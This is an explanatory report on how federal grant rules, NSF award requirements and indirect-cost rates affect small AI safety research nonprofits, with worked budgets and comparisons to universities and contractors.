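# Federal grant compliance and audit costs for small AI safety research groups

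## How federal research money reaches AI safety groups

Federal grant compliance is the work an organisation does to accept, spend and account for research money from the United States government. It includes registering with federal systems, charging only allowed costs, documenting staff time, filing reports and, above a certain level of spending, paying for an outside audit. Large universities have offices that do this work, while a small organisation has to assign it to existing staff or pay for outside help.

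AI safety research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems reliable, understandable and controllable. Universities and AI companies do much of this research. Small AI safety groups, which are nonprofits with roughly 3 to 30 staff, do some of it. They work on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend) or on AI assurance (testing whether a system behaves as it should). A few people work alone as independent researchers. Federal agencies fund research on the same subjects, and the legal form of the funding strongly affects who can accept it.

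### Grants, cooperative agreements and contracts

Congress sorted federal funding agreements into three kinds in 1978. Under the U.S. Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021), an agency must use a procurement contract when its main purpose is to acquire property or services for the government's direct benefit. When its main purpose is to support a public aim that a law authorises, the agency uses a grant if it expects no substantial part in the work, and a cooperative agreement if it expects one. An agency that wants a testing tool for its own analysts buys it under a contract. An agency that wants to add to public knowledge of how neural networks fail makes a grant, or signs a cooperative agreement if its staff will help run the research. An agency may also choose a contract whenever it decides that one is appropriate in a specific instance.

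One stated purpose of that law was to help "eliminate unnecessary administrative requirements on recipients", so complaints about paperwork are at least as old as the present system.

Federal contracts fall under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rules. Grants and cooperative agreements fall under the Uniform Guidance, the government-wide rules in Title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations, Part 200 (2 CFR 200). Some agencies can also sign "other transactions", which are exempt from most of both sets of rules.

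The National Science Foundation (NSF), an independent agency that funds research in most fields of science and engineering, mainly uses grants, and most of its awards work by cost reimbursement, according to its *Proposal & Award Policies & Procedures Guide* (2024). NSF pays allowable costs up to a ceiling, and the recipient answers for them through technical progress, accounts and financial reports. NSF can instead make a fixed amount award, which does not depend on what the recipient actually spends. Accountability then rests mainly on results, and NSF acknowledges that this reduces record-keeping for both sides. But NSF reserves fixed amount awards for certain programmes and special circumstances, so a small group will normally receive a cost-reimbursement award, with the extra record-keeping it requires.

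With a standard grant, NSF commits support for the whole period at the start. With a continuing grant, it commits support for an initial period, usually a year, and adds later instalments if funds are available and the results merit them. When an instalment is late, a university can keep paying a researcher more easily than a nonprofit with a few months of reserves can.

### Who competes for the money

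NSF makes awards to about 3,000 organisations, of which universities are the most familiar. When a professor has a research idea, the university submits the proposal and, if it wins, becomes the recipient, which holds the award and is responsible for it. A sponsored-research office handles the formalities. At Georgia Tech (2024), for example, a contracting officer in that office makes the certifications that NSF requires with a proposal. The university spreads the salaries of such officers across all the awards it holds.

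Established contractors are companies and large research institutes that do much of their business with the government and have designed their accounting for that work. According to NSF, a company that wins one of its awards follows the cost principles in the Federal Acquisition Regulation and the administrative parts of the Uniform Guidance. A firm that already sells to the government therefore knows the cost rules before its first grant. However, its access to NSF funding is less secure than a university's. NSF accepts proposals from companies when a particular call allows them, and may fund an unsolicited proposal if the project has special national importance, draws on special resources or has unusual merit.

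NSF's *Chapter I*, the part of its guide on who may apply, lists independent research laboratories and similar nonprofit organisations as eligible applicants alongside universities, and sets no minimum size. A small AI safety group based in the United States can therefore apply to NSF's general programmes in its own name. It can also join as a subrecipient, doing part of the work under another organisation's award. The organisation that passes the money on, called the pass-through entity, must then monitor how the group spends it.

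NSF does not accept applications from independent researchers, except for its postdoctoral fellowships, because recipients must be able to show that they can meet the requirements of 2 CFR 200. It advises these researchers to affiliate with an organisation that can.

NSF can set stricter rules for an individual call for proposals than its general policy does. It can restrict the types of applicant, cap the number of proposals from each organisation, require applicants to share the cost or limit the overhead it will pay. AI Forge, a joint programme of NSF and the defence research agency DARPA on AI interpretability, control and robustness, will fund "university-led" research, so a small nonprofit could have a supporting role at most.

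### The Uniform Guidance and the terms that agencies add

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and management, writes the Uniform Guidance. Its formal name is the title of the eCFR's *Uniform Administrative Requirements, Cost Principles, and Audit Requirements for Federal Awards* (2026), the government's online text of the rules. That name also describes the contents fairly well. After a subpart of definitions come three parts of substance:

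- Administrative requirements (Subparts B to D) govern what an agency does before it makes an award and what a recipient must do afterwards.
- Cost principles (Subpart E) govern which costs a recipient may charge. They cover both direct costs, which belong to one project, such as a researcher's salary or cloud computing for an experiment, and indirect costs, which several activities share, such as rent, accounting and legal advice.
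- Audit requirements (Subpart F) govern the single audit, a yearly organisation-wide audit for bodies that spend $1 million or more of federal awards in a year.

The appendices set out separate methods for calculating the indirect costs of universities and nonprofits. Under the purpose clause in the eCFR (2026), the cost principles do not determine how much of a project the government funds, so a group may have to cover an allowable cost from other money.

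The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) ranks the rules that govern a grant, with the statute that authorises the programme first, then federal regulations, including the Uniform Guidance (2 CFR 200), and then the agency's own guidance and the terms of the individual award. NSF's guide and award conditions belong to the last layer. The Uniform Guidance prevails where they conflict with it and applies where they don't address an issue.

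The Uniform Guidance (2 CFR Part 200) forbids agencies to add requirements unless one of its own exceptions, a statute, a regulation or an executive order provides for them, but these exceptions leave a fair amount of room. An NSF applicant in late 2026 has to read Part 200, NSF's 2024 guide, a supplement that took effect in December 2025 and the call for proposals. NSF is also preparing to replace the guide. *Comments of the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology* (2026) responds to the second draft of the replacement, after a first round in which NSF received more than 3,000 comments. A university assigns one specialist to learn the new text on behalf of hundreds of researchers, while a six-person group has to take someone away from research temporarily to read it.

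Before 2013, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued its rules for federal awards as circulars, with separate cost principles for universities and for nonprofits. *Uniform Administrative Requirements, Cost Principles, and Audit Requirements for Federal Awards* (2013) merged eight circulars into one text to ease administrative burden and to reduce waste, fraud and abuse. These aims conflict, since much of the burden consists of keeping the records that let an auditor detect waste. The 2013 text also introduced a flat overhead rate of 10% for organisations that had never negotiated one, which OMB said would remove a potential barrier to receiving federal money. Award-making agencies, including the Department of Transportation, then gave the guidance legal force through a joint rule.

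OMB revised the text in 2020 and again in 2024. In the 2024 revision, in effect since 1 October of that year, OMB required agencies' prior approval for fewer spending decisions, told agencies to write their funding notices in plain language and raised the flat overhead rate to 15%. That revision remains in force. OMB proposed another in May 2026, but Congress has blocked it through 11 December, according to the National Association of Counties' *Congress passes short-term funding bill* (2026).

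### How compliance could steer the money

The White House gave the barrier to small organisations as one of its reasons for the 2024 revision. According to its announcement, *The Biden-Harris Administration Finalizes Guidance to Make Grants More Accessible and Transparent* (2024), high administrative costs mean that "some worthy projects never seek or obtain funding". The announcement contains no estimate of how many.

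Applied to AI safety, the claim is that compliance costs steer federal money toward universities and established contractors and away from small groups that could have done the work. This is true only if small groups receive less than their research merits and compliance costs are the cause. Small groups could easily be underfunded for other reasons.

Agencies could steer money in several ways, the bluntest being a rule that excludes small groups, such as a call for university-led projects. Such a rule may have nothing to do with compliance, because the agency may want to train doctoral students.

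Fixed compliance costs hardly change with the size of the award, so they weigh most on organisations with few staff and small grants. Proposal writing gives a sense of scale. NSF estimates that each proposal takes 120 hours of work, and it receives more than 43,000 proposals a year for about 8,300 awards, according to R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access*. Counting unsuccessful proposals, that is roughly 620 hours of work per award, or about a third of one person's working year. The 120 hours are an average over all applicants, and a group without a grants office may well need more.

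NSF generally tells new recipients without a negotiated rate to budget indirect costs at 15%. If a group's actual shared costs, such as rent and bookkeeping, are higher, every federal project leaves some of them unreimbursed, and the shortfall grows with the award. The group then needs a donor to cover the difference.

Finally, agencies may prefer recipients with a record. The Uniform Guidance provides for a review of the risk that applicants pose (eCFR, *2 CFR Part 200*, 2026), and an organisation with no federal history gives a cautious official less evidence to judge it by. But an executive order of August 2025 directs agencies to spread discretionary awards beyond "a select group of repeat players" and to favour institutions with lower indirect-cost rates (Inside Government Contracts, *White House Issues Executive Order Focused on Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, 2025). The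 order is evidence that the White House believed incumbents had an advantage, but it does not measure any such advantage. A small group on the flat 15% indirect-cost rate might even benefit from the preference for lower rates, while losing money on each award it won.

### Other explanations, and how to tell them apart

Small groups might receive little federal money for reasons unrelated to paperwork. Their research may fit the calls for proposals poorly, for instance when an agency wants a working defence system and the group studies abstract questions about how AI systems form goals. They may never have applied, or private philanthropy may already give them as much as they can use, on easier terms.

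| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| A rule bars small groups | Calls exclude them in writing, and they win awards where the text lets them in |
| Fixed compliance costs deter them | Groups start on a call and abandon it over the paperwork; more of them enter when the same topic comes with lighter terms |
| Unpaid overhead deters them | Groups decline awards or need a donor's top-up; interest grows when the flat rate rises, as it did in October 2024 |
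| Agencies prefer a record | Small groups apply but lose more often than established applicants with similar review scores |
| Poor fit with the call | Small groups stay away even when terms are light, and appear when a call names their kind of work |
| No application, for reasons other than cost | Groups report that they did not know of the call or never considered federal money |
| Enough philanthropic money | Well-funded groups stay away while poorer ones apply; applications rise when private funding falls |

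The lack of federal funding is hardest to explain for groups that never applied. Public award data list only winners, so they don't show whether a group gave up after reading the audit rules or had never heard of the programme. There can also be more than one reason. A group with easy access to private money will refuse a compliance burden that a poorer group would accept, so philanthropy and compliance costs both help explain its decision. The best comparison would be between awards of the same size and on the same topic that differ only in their terms, but programmes with lighter terms often have different eligibility rules too.

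This report draws on five kinds of evidence. Rule texts and audit records show what recipients must do and what happens when they fall short. A worked budget estimates what those duties cost a group of six, while surveys and cost studies measure the burden on real organisations. Award records from AI safety programmes identify who received the money. Programmes that use other funding instruments come closest to testing what happens when the grant rules don't apply.

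## What the rules require from registration to close-out

A group that wants an NSF grant has to register with the government before submitting a proposal and keep its records for three years after NSF closes the award. Most of the duties in between come from the Uniform Guidance and from NSF's 2024 guide, which NSF plans to replace in early 2027.

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for AI safety research, offered up to $800,000 over three years for smaller projects and up to $1.5 million over four years for larger ones. NSF ran it with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, accepted proposals from nonprofit research laboratories as well as universities, and applied its ordinary guide. A six-person group with an $800,000 award would spend about $267,000 of federal money a year, under the same basic rules as a university with hundreds of awards.

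### Before the award

Applicants must first register in SAM.gov (the System for Award Management), the federal government's main database of organisations it deals with. NSF will not accept a proposal from an applicant without an active registration and a Unique Entity Identifier. SAM validates the organisation's identity and the tax authority then does its own check, so a new group risks missing the deadline if it waits until that week to register. NSF published its call for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems proposals 88 days before the first deadline.

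The group must renew its SAM registration every year. If the registration lapses, NSF will not approve a new award or make payments on an existing one, and reactivating a lapsed registration takes longer than renewing an active one. A subrecipient needs an identifier and an account on Research.gov, NSF's online system, but not a full SAM registration.

NSF tightened its research-security rules in December 2025. Under NSF's *Important Notice No. 149* (2025), all senior and key people on a proposal must complete a training course in the 12 months before submission and certify that they have done so. The organisation's authorised representative certifies the same for the whole team. The representative must also certify that nobody on the team belongs to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program", a type of recruitment scheme that Congress has barred from federally funded research. Lead researchers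 repeat that certification every year.

The training is a small burden because NSF and four other large funders all accept the same condensed online module. Keeping records takes more work, since the organisation must hold copies of the contracts and agreements behind its senior people's foreign appointments and other outside support, and produce them if NSF asks. A researcher with a visiting post abroad and two private fellowships therefore adds to the group's paperwork.

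Research security is one area where agencies have scaled the rules to the size of the recipient, so universities have more to do than small nonprofits. NSF requires only universities to certify that they have a plan for research-ethics training, to report foreign funding from sources associated with countries such as China and Russia, and to certify that they have no unapproved agreement with a Confucius Institute, a cultural centre that the Chinese government funds. The National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, requires a full research-security programme only from institutions with more than $50 million a year in federal science funding, according to UMBC's *Implementation of NIH Research Security Policies*.

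A small group may have more trouble with foreign collaborators. NSF requires a justification for any money that goes to a foreign organisation or individual, including consultants. A group in California that wants to pay an alignment researcher in London has to explain why British funding can't cover the work, why the researcher can do it more effectively than an American could, and what expertise and opportunities the United States would gain.

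NSF also examines a new recipient's finances. According to NSF's *Information for First-Time Awardees*, an organisation must be able to sustain its normal operations without NSF money, and "limited revenue streams" may be a sign of difficulty. Many small AI safety groups depend on one or two philanthropic funders, so they could look weak on this point even with two years of funding in the bank. But NSF usually focuses on the ratio of assets to liabilities, and a group with savings and no debt would do well on that measure.

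The group completes NSF's *Financial Management Systems Questionnaire* and attaches audited financial statements for its last two years or, if it has none, unaudited statements and tax returns. It can therefore enter the federal grant system without having paid for an outside audit. However, the form has no alternative for an organisation less than two years old.

Most of the questionnaire concerns accounting. NSF asks whether the organisation can produce a separate ledger for each grant, compare spending with each budget line, and prevent commitments that exceed the grant. It also checks for segregation of duties, which means that no one person controls an accounting entry, cash withdrawal, purchase or report from start to finish. In a group with a director, four researchers and a part-time bookkeeper, the director can approve a purchase and the bookkeeper can record it, but somebody else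 has to check the director's own spending. A board member or an outside accountant may have to do this.

Segregation of duties is also a practical obstacle for independent researchers. A researcher who set up a one-person nonprofit to get around NSF's bar on unaffiliated applicants would have nobody to share control of the money with.

Finally, the group needs written policies on, among other things, how it decides whether a cost is allowable, records staff time, handles federal cash and, if it passes money on, selects and monitors subrecipients. The director of a small group usually has to write these policies or pay someone else to. In a sample review letter, NSF describes an organisation that had never documented its accounting procedures, so the reviewers could not complete that part of their work. The organisation then wrote a comprehensive set of policies.

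The group has to pay its staff from other sources while all this happens. NSF advises applicants to allow up to six months for review, and generally makes an award within 30 days of a programme's recommendation. Organisations with no NSF award in the previous five years may wait longer.

### Which costs the grant can pay for

Once the award starts, every charge has to pass the tests in eCFR's *§ 200.403 Factors affecting allowability of costs*. The main ones are these:

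- The cost must be necessary and reasonable for the project.
- It must be allocable, which means that the project the government is paying for actually benefits from it.
- The organisation must treat it consistently. It can't charge a cost directly to a federal grant if it treats the same kind of cost, in like circumstances, as overhead elsewhere.
- The organisation must document it adequately.

The cost must also be recorded under generally accepted accounting principles, stay within any limits in the award and normally fall within the approved budget period. No other federal award may pay for the same cost. OMB's blocked proposal of May 2026 would add restrictions on publication and conference costs, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *Understanding Proposed Changes to Federal Grantmaking Requirements* (2026).

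Cloud computing shows how the tests work together. Suppose a group buys $60,000 of cloud credits and uses 70% of them on an NSF project and 30% on a foundation project. It can charge NSF $42,000. To defend that figure, it needs usage records that separate the two projects, so researchers have to label their computing jobs from the first day. If the group treats cloud computing as general overhead in its foundation budget, it also has to explain why the NSF share is a direct cost. If the provider donated the credits, the group can't charge NSF for them because it incurred no cost.

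NSF warns that reviewers may question equipment bought in the last 90 days of an award and large supply purchases in the last 30 days, because these look like restocking for the next project. A group that buys a GPU server two months before its award ends needs to be able to justify the purchase, even if its experiments have only just reached the stage that requires the server.

When a grant pays for outside researchers to attend a training event, their travel and stipends are "participant support costs". NSF requires recipients to track these costs separately, excludes them from the overhead calculation, and must approve any use of the money for another purpose. A group that runs a summer school on AI safety would therefore receive no overhead on the stipends, even though organising the event uses its staff and office.

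### Salary records

Salaries are usually a small research group's largest cost, and they have the most detailed documentation rules. Under eCFR's *§ 200.430 Compensation—personal services*, salary charges must be based on records that accurately reflect the work people did. The records must cover all of an employee's paid time, including time funded by private donors. This lets an auditor check that the percentages of time charged to each funder add up to 100 and that two funders have not paid for the same hours.

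A budget estimate alone is not enough to support a salary charge. If a group expects a researcher to spend half of her time on the NSF project and half on a foundation's, it may provisionally charge NSF half of her salary, but it must later check what she did and correct the charge if necessary. Fluctuations of a month or two do not matter as long as the division is reasonable over the longer term. If a new AI model comes out and she spends five months testing it for the foundation, the group must reduce the charge to NSF.

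The rule allows the organisation some choice of method. Records may show percentages of effort instead of hours, but the employer must record daily hours for employees who qualify for overtime. NSF requires time reports only from people who work on federal projects, and lets the organisation decide how often to certify them, as long as the frequency is reasonable and consistent. A supervisor or another colleague who knows the work signs each report. NSF also asks in its questionnaire whether the finance department verifies these records, which is difficult to answer for a group without one.

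The rules explicitly allow universities not to assess precisely how much teaching, research and administration each contribute to academic work, because the three overlap (eCFR). Nonprofits have no equivalent concession, though their researchers' time can be just as mixed. For example, a director may discuss an experiment, a fundraising bid and a hiring decision in the same meeting.

Groups may need to pay high salaries because AI companies compete for the same researchers. Under the same eCFR section, pay is reasonable if it matches what the organisation pays for similar work on its other projects or, if it has none, what the relevant labour market pays. A group can therefore charge a high salary to the grant if its private donors already pay that rate. It can expect more scrutiny if it raises salaries sharply as federal money becomes a larger share of its funding. It must also determine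 that its directors' and officers' pay is reasonable for the services they perform, which matters when the founder is also the lead researcher.

### Purchases, changes of plan and cash

Purchasing rules depend on the size of the transaction. The Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Guidance for Federal Grants* lists $15,000 as the current limit for a "micro-purchase", which a recipient can generally make without collecting quotes. For larger purchases, up to $350,000, the recipient can still use informal methods but normally has to compare quotes from several suppliers. The $42,000 of cloud computing in the example above falls into this range. The group could avoid the comparison by certifying a higher micro-purchase limit for itself, up to $50,000, but it would have to renew the certification every year and document its justification. This provision appears in the copy of the rule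 on CustomsMobile, which republishes federal regulations.

NSF gives researchers a fair amount of freedom over their methods. Under *Chapter VII*, the part of NSF's guide on managing an award, they may switch to a more promising method and must notify NSF only if the change is significant. They need approval in advance to change the project's objectives or scope. A team that planned to detect deception in AI models by reading their internal activity could probably try a different detection technique, but would need permission to study cyberattacks instead. The approval rule matters in AI safety because the field moves fast enough that a question can lose its interest within a three-year grant.

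Staff changes can be harder for a small group to manage. The organisation must ask NSF for approval if a lead researcher will be away from the project for more than three months or will cut the planned time on it by a quarter or more. If the lead researcher leaves, perhaps for a job at an AI company, the organisation has to nominate a substitute, transfer the award or close it. A university department often has another professor who can take over, but in a six-person group the lead researcher may be the only one with the right expertise.

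A group needs NSF's approval to pass part of the research to another organisation, unless the original award includes the arrangement. A group that does this has the duties of a pass-through entity, which include assessing the partner's risk before signing an agreement. Buying a routine service, such as data labelling, does not create these duties.

A federal grant can't serve as a cash reserve. NSF expects recipients to have written procedures for spending federal money soon after they receive it. A foundation may pay for a whole year in advance, which lets a group survive a late payment from another funder. With federal money, the group needs enough cash of its own to get through an interruption in payments. A lapsed SAM registration can cause an interruption, as can a late report on a grant that NSF pays in instalments.

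### Reports, records and close-out

NSF requires an annual technical report in a standard format covering accomplishments, publications and other products, participants, impact and problems. The report is due 90 days before the budget period ends, so the lead researcher has to describe a year's work after about nine months. Within 120 days after the award ends, the researcher submits a final annual report and a summary of two or three paragraphs for the public. Recipients must also be able to account accurately for spending on each award, but they do not have to match it to technical results in the annual report.

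The penalties for late reports could badly affect a small group. When a final report is overdue, NSF delays other pending proposals from every lead researcher on the award until the report arrives. If the same two people lead all of the group's projects, one overdue report can delay all of its pending NSF proposals. If required reports are still missing a year after the award ends, NSF must report the failure to a government-wide database on recipients' performance.

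For awards since January 2026, researchers must deposit their papers in NSF's public repository at publication, without the 12-month delay NSF used to allow, according to the University of Maine's *National Science Foundation Policy Update (NSF PAPPG 24-1 Supplement 2)*. They must also share all the data behind a paper when the paper is published. NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) requires a justification for any exception in the project's data management plan.

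Some AI safety data is hazardous, such as a set of prompts that reliably make a model give dangerous instructions. The data management plan is part of the proposal, so the group should ask for an exception to data sharing before the experiments begin, when it may not yet know what they will produce.

NSF closes the award financially 120 days after it expires, using the costs recorded by then. The recipient may charge the administrative costs of closing it out until the final reports are due (eCFR). It then has to keep its records for three more years, or longer in some cases. For a three-year award, a group that buys a computer in the first month has to keep the invoice for more than six years. The same applies to cloud usage records, so the group needs its own copies in case the provider deletes them.

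### Which duties weigh most on a small group

The rules contain no prices, but the nature of each duty shows roughly how its cost behaves.

| Duty | How the cost behaves | Has a university already met it? |
|---|---|---|
| SAM.gov registration | Fixed, with a yearly renewal | Yes |
| Research-security training and certificates | Grows with the number of senior researchers | It has the system, but must train people and meet extra duties |
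| NSF's review of a new recipient | Fixed, mostly at the start | Yes, if NSF funds it regularly |
| Accounting system and written policies | Mostly fixed, with a large initial part | Yes |
| Evidence for each cost | Grows with the number of transactions | No, but it has staff for the work |
| Salary records | Grows with staff numbers and with the funders each person works for | It has the system, but staff must certify their time |
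| Purchasing | Grows with the number of purchases above $15,000 | It has a purchasing office |
| Prior approvals | Grows with the number of changes to the project | No, but an administrator can submit the requests |
| Technical reports | Roughly fixed for each award | No, the lead researcher must write them |
| Close-out and record retention | Partly fixed for each award, partly growing with transactions | It has a routine for the work |

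A university's advantage is greatest at the start. A professor who wins an $800,000 grant has to write the same annual reports as the director of a small nonprofit, but doesn't have to set up an accounting system or write a purchasing policy. The nonprofit would have less setup to do for a second grant because it could reuse its policies. The first award therefore takes the most staff time, and a group that expects to win only one has the least reason to apply.

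OMB's 2024 revision of the Uniform Guidance did little to reduce these initial costs, since a group still has to register, keep separate ledgers and have written policies. Apart from the higher flat overhead rate, the changes mainly reduced work that grows with a project's activity, such as requests for prior approval. The revision also raised the equipment threshold from $5,000 to $10,000, so a $7,000 workstation now counts as a supply. The group can therefore charge overhead on the purchase and doesn't have to follow the special rules for equipment.

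NSF has also been slow to update its own documents, so first-time applicants have to work out which passages are out of date. NSF applied the revised rules to new awards from October 2024 but corrected the equipment threshold in its guide only in December 2025, through NSF's first supplement. For prior approvals, the guide still refers readers to the Research Terms and Conditions, an older set of award terms. According to NSF's presentation on the change, new awards have not cited those terms since October 2024. The accounting questionnaire still gives the single audit threshold as $750,000, although it is now $1 million.

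### How procurement contracts differ

Companies follow the cost principles of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) on both procurement contracts and NSF awards. Like the grant rules, the FAR requires costs to be reasonable, allocable and within the terms of the agreement. A nonprofit that takes a procurement contract generally keeps the cost principles of the Uniform Guidance, because the FAR refers nonprofits to them. The cost tests are therefore a fairly small part of the difference between grants and procurement contracts.

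The accounting review matters more. Before an agency signs a contract that reimburses costs, it must be satisfied that the contractor's accounting system can track them. The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which often does this review for Pentagon contracts, checks whether the company separates direct from indirect costs, assigns costs to individual contracts and records its employees' time. NSF looks for largely the same features, so a contractor that has passed can answer NSF's questionnaire from existing manuals. A new nonprofit may have to change its bookkeeping before it can answer.

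Defence contracts can also require a certificate under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's scheme for checking how contractors protect information. Level 1 has 15 basic requirements, and the company assesses itself every year. Level 2 has 110 requirements and applies to companies that handle sensitive but unclassified information, many of which must pay an outside assessor every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements and a government assessment. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because even a small company needs secure systems and written procedures before it can pass. CMMC does not apply to grants, so a small group can accept an NSF grant without it, but would probably need a certificate to work on a Pentagon contract for AI testing.

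## Indirect-cost rates and what they leave unpaid

One formula determines how much a federal grant pays towards an organisation's shared costs:

overhead = rate × MTDC

The indirect-cost rate applies only to the part of a project's direct costs called modified total direct costs (MTDC). Many universities have negotiated rates above 50%, compared with the flat 15% rate.

### Which costs carry overhead

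The eCFR defines modified total direct costs (MTDC) to include salaries, fringe benefits, materials and supplies, services, travel and only the first $50,000 of each subaward. MTDC excludes equipment and other capital spending, rental costs, tuition, scholarships, participant support costs and patient care. The $50,000 limit applies once per subaward, regardless of how many years it runs.

The exclusions exist because paying overhead on the full price of an expensive machine would give the buyer too much. A $500,000 machine doesn't need ten times as much bookkeeping as a $50,000 one.

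The treatment of computing matters most for AI research. Cloud computing is a service, so it normally counts towards modified total direct costs (MTDC). A server that lasts more than a year and costs $10,000 or more is excluded as equipment. At a 15% rate, a group that spends $60,000 on cloud computing receives $9,000 for overhead, but it receives nothing for overhead if it spends the same amount on a server, even though it has to house, power and maintain the server.

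If a group's own accounts set a threshold for capital assets below $10,000, the lower figure applies. With a $5,000 threshold, for example, a $7,000 workstation counts as equipment. A group can avoid this by raising its threshold before the award starts. Buying a server in pieces doesn't keep it under the threshold, because the price includes the accessories that make the machine usable. The exclusion of rental costs may also affect a group that rents whole machines in a data centre, so it would be sensible to ask the agency before counting the rent as a service.

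### One award at three rates

Suppose a group plans a project with $650,000 of direct costs:

| Item | Direct cost | Part that counts towards MTDC |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries and benefits | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Cloud computing | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| One server | $60,000 | $0 |
| One subaward | $90,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $650,000 | $550,000 |

The overhead then depends on the rate:

| Rate | Overhead | Total award | Overhead as a share of all direct costs |
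|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (flat rate) | $82,500 | $732,500 | 12.7% |
| 35% (the group's true overhead) | $192,500 | $842,500 | 29.6% |
| 55% (a university's negotiated rate) | $302,500 | $952,500 | 46.5% |

A group that charges 15% for overhead when its true rate is 35% falls $110,000 short, about 13% of the project's full cost. A university would receive $220,000 more than the group for the same research. If the university's shared costs are as high as its rate implies, the extra money only covers those costs.

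The comparison changes when a call limits the size of awards, because overhead normally has to fit within the limit. Under the $800,000 limit for smaller projects in NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call, the group, at 15%, could do everything in the first table with $67,500 to spare. The university would have to cut about $98,000 of salaries to make room for its overhead. The flat rate therefore makes the group's research cheaper for the funder, but whoever covers the group's shortfall pays part of the cost.

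### The flat rate and its limits

The federal rules call the flat rate the de minimis rate. Any recipient without a current negotiated rate can use it indefinitely, without documents to justify it. Agencies can't insist on a lower rate unless a statute or regulation requires one. Because recipients don't have to prove their actual overhead, a group with very low shared costs could receive more for overhead than it spends.

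A group that chooses the flat rate must use it on all its federal awards until it negotiates another. It can't use the rate on a cost-reimbursement contract it holds directly with the government, so a group that wants such a contract from the Pentagon would have to work out its actual overhead first.

Some groups can reduce the shortfall by charging more of their costs directly. The eCFR lists cybersecurity, data systems and programme evaluation as costs that may be direct when they relate to a specific award. Administrative salaries are harder to charge this way because the work must be integral to the award, the group must be able to identify the person with the award, and it can't also recover the salary through overhead. A group might be able to charge half the salary of an operations manager who spends half of her time running a federally funded summer school, but it could not directly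 charge the salary of one who pays the rent and runs the payroll.

### Negotiating a rate

A negotiated rate reflects an organisation's actual shared costs. The agency that provides most of the organisation's direct federal funding normally reviews its accounts and agrees the rate. As Graduate School USA's *The Negotiated Indirect Cost Rate Agreement* explains, that decision applies to all of the organisation's federal funders. NSF negotiates only with organisations that receive most of their direct federal funding from it, so a group with a small NSF grant and a larger defence grant would have to negotiate with another agency.

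To calculate its indirect-cost rate, a group sorts a year's spending into direct costs, shared costs and costs that the government doesn't pay. It then divides the allowable shared costs by the direct costs that form the base. With $350,000 of allowable shared costs and a base of $1 million, the rate is 35%.

The government generally won't pay for lobbying or public relations, but a group must still include their costs in the base for its indirect-cost rate, which assigns those activities a share of rent and administration. A group that does alignment research and also campaigns for AI legislation will therefore have a lower rate than if it left the campaign costs out.

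A senior official, probably the director in a group of six, has to certify the indirect-cost rate proposal. The first proposal is due within three months of the award's start, and a new one is due within six months of the end of each financial year. NSF generally tells new recipients to budget at 15%, so a higher rate is likely to help more with the second award than with the first.

Setting a final rate can take a long time because a year's actual costs are known only after it ends. Until then, the group can charge an estimated, provisional rate, which the agency later replaces with a final rate based on the accounts. Suppose an award starts on 1 January 2027 and the group's financial year is the calendar year. The first proposal is due by the end of March 2027, but the figures for 2027 aren't due until the end of June 2028. The group could wait 18 months, plus the agency's review time,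 to learn how much overhead it earned in the first year.

If the final rate is lower than the provisional one, the group has to return the difference. This can happen when a group wins new funding. For example, if a foundation grant increases its base from $1 million to $1.25 million while its shared costs stay at $350,000, its rate falls from 35% to 28%. If the group charged 35% on $200,000 of MTDC, it collected $70,000 but was entitled to only $56,000, so it owes the government $14,000 that it may already have spent on rent.

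If the final rate is higher, the group can collect the difference only if the award has money left. NSF's draft of its new grant policy would make this explicit by stating that recovery of indirect costs is subject to the availability of funds, according to COSSA's *NSF Seeks Comment on Grant Policy Revisions, Due Aug. 24*.

If an agency finds that an organisation's past calculated rate included costs the government doesn't allow, the organisation must refund the federal share with interest. A group on the flat rate avoids this recalculation because it never submitted any costs, but it would still have to repay overhead charged on the wrong items, such as the server in the example.

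Whether negotiating a rate is worthwhile depends mainly on how much federal money the group spends. On the example award, raising the rate from 15% to 35% would bring in an additional $110,000. A group with only $50,000 of federal MTDC a year would gain $10,000 a year from the same increase, and preparing a new rate proposal every year could use up much of that.

### Why universities have higher rates

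The government has covered overhead since the Second World War. *Indirect Cost Recovery and American Innovation*, a policy brief by the economists Pierre Azoulay, Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat for the think tank Institute for Progress, traces the system to the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development. The office wanted universities to neither make nor lose money on war research, and paid them overhead equal to 50% of the salaries on its contracts.

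After the war, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) was less generous, capping overhead at 8% of total costs, then at 15% from 1958 and 20% from 1963. Universities still said they were losing money. In 1966 Congress conceded the caps were too low, and agencies moved to rates based on what each institution spent.

A university's indirect-cost rate has two parts. The facilities part covers depreciation on buildings and equipment, interest on some debt, and operation and maintenance. The administrative part covers work such as accounting, personnel management and compliance. Agencies generally apply an institution's rate to all its grants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Indirect Costs Policy for Research Grants* (2026). An AI project that needs only desks and cloud computing can therefore bring in overhead at a rate that reflects the cost of biology laboratories.

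Since 1991, the government has capped the administrative part of the indirect-cost rate at 26%, but only for universities. On the example award, a university could receive at most $143,000 for administration, so at least $159,500 of its $302,500 in overhead would have to be for facilities. A university already at the cap gets no extra overhead when it hires another compliance officer.

Nonprofits have no such cap, so a small group with a negotiated rate could recover compliance costs that a university would have to absorb. IFP reports that independent research institutes and hospitals tend to have higher rates than universities, and suggests the cap may be why. The rules on rates favour organisations with enough federal money to make a negotiation worthwhile, whether or not they are universities, and few small AI safety groups are likely to have that much.

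### What institutions actually receive

A university with a 55% indirect-cost rate receives less than 55 cents per dollar of direct costs, because some of those costs carry no overhead. Azoulay, Gross and Sampat (2025) measured the difference in *Indirect Cost Recovery in U.S. Innovation Policy*, using data on 354 universities, hospitals and research institutes that received about 85% of NIH funding over 20 years. They took each institution's negotiated rate from its agreement with the government. They calculated its effective rate by dividing the total NIH paid it for indirect costs in a year by the total NIH paid it for direct costs.

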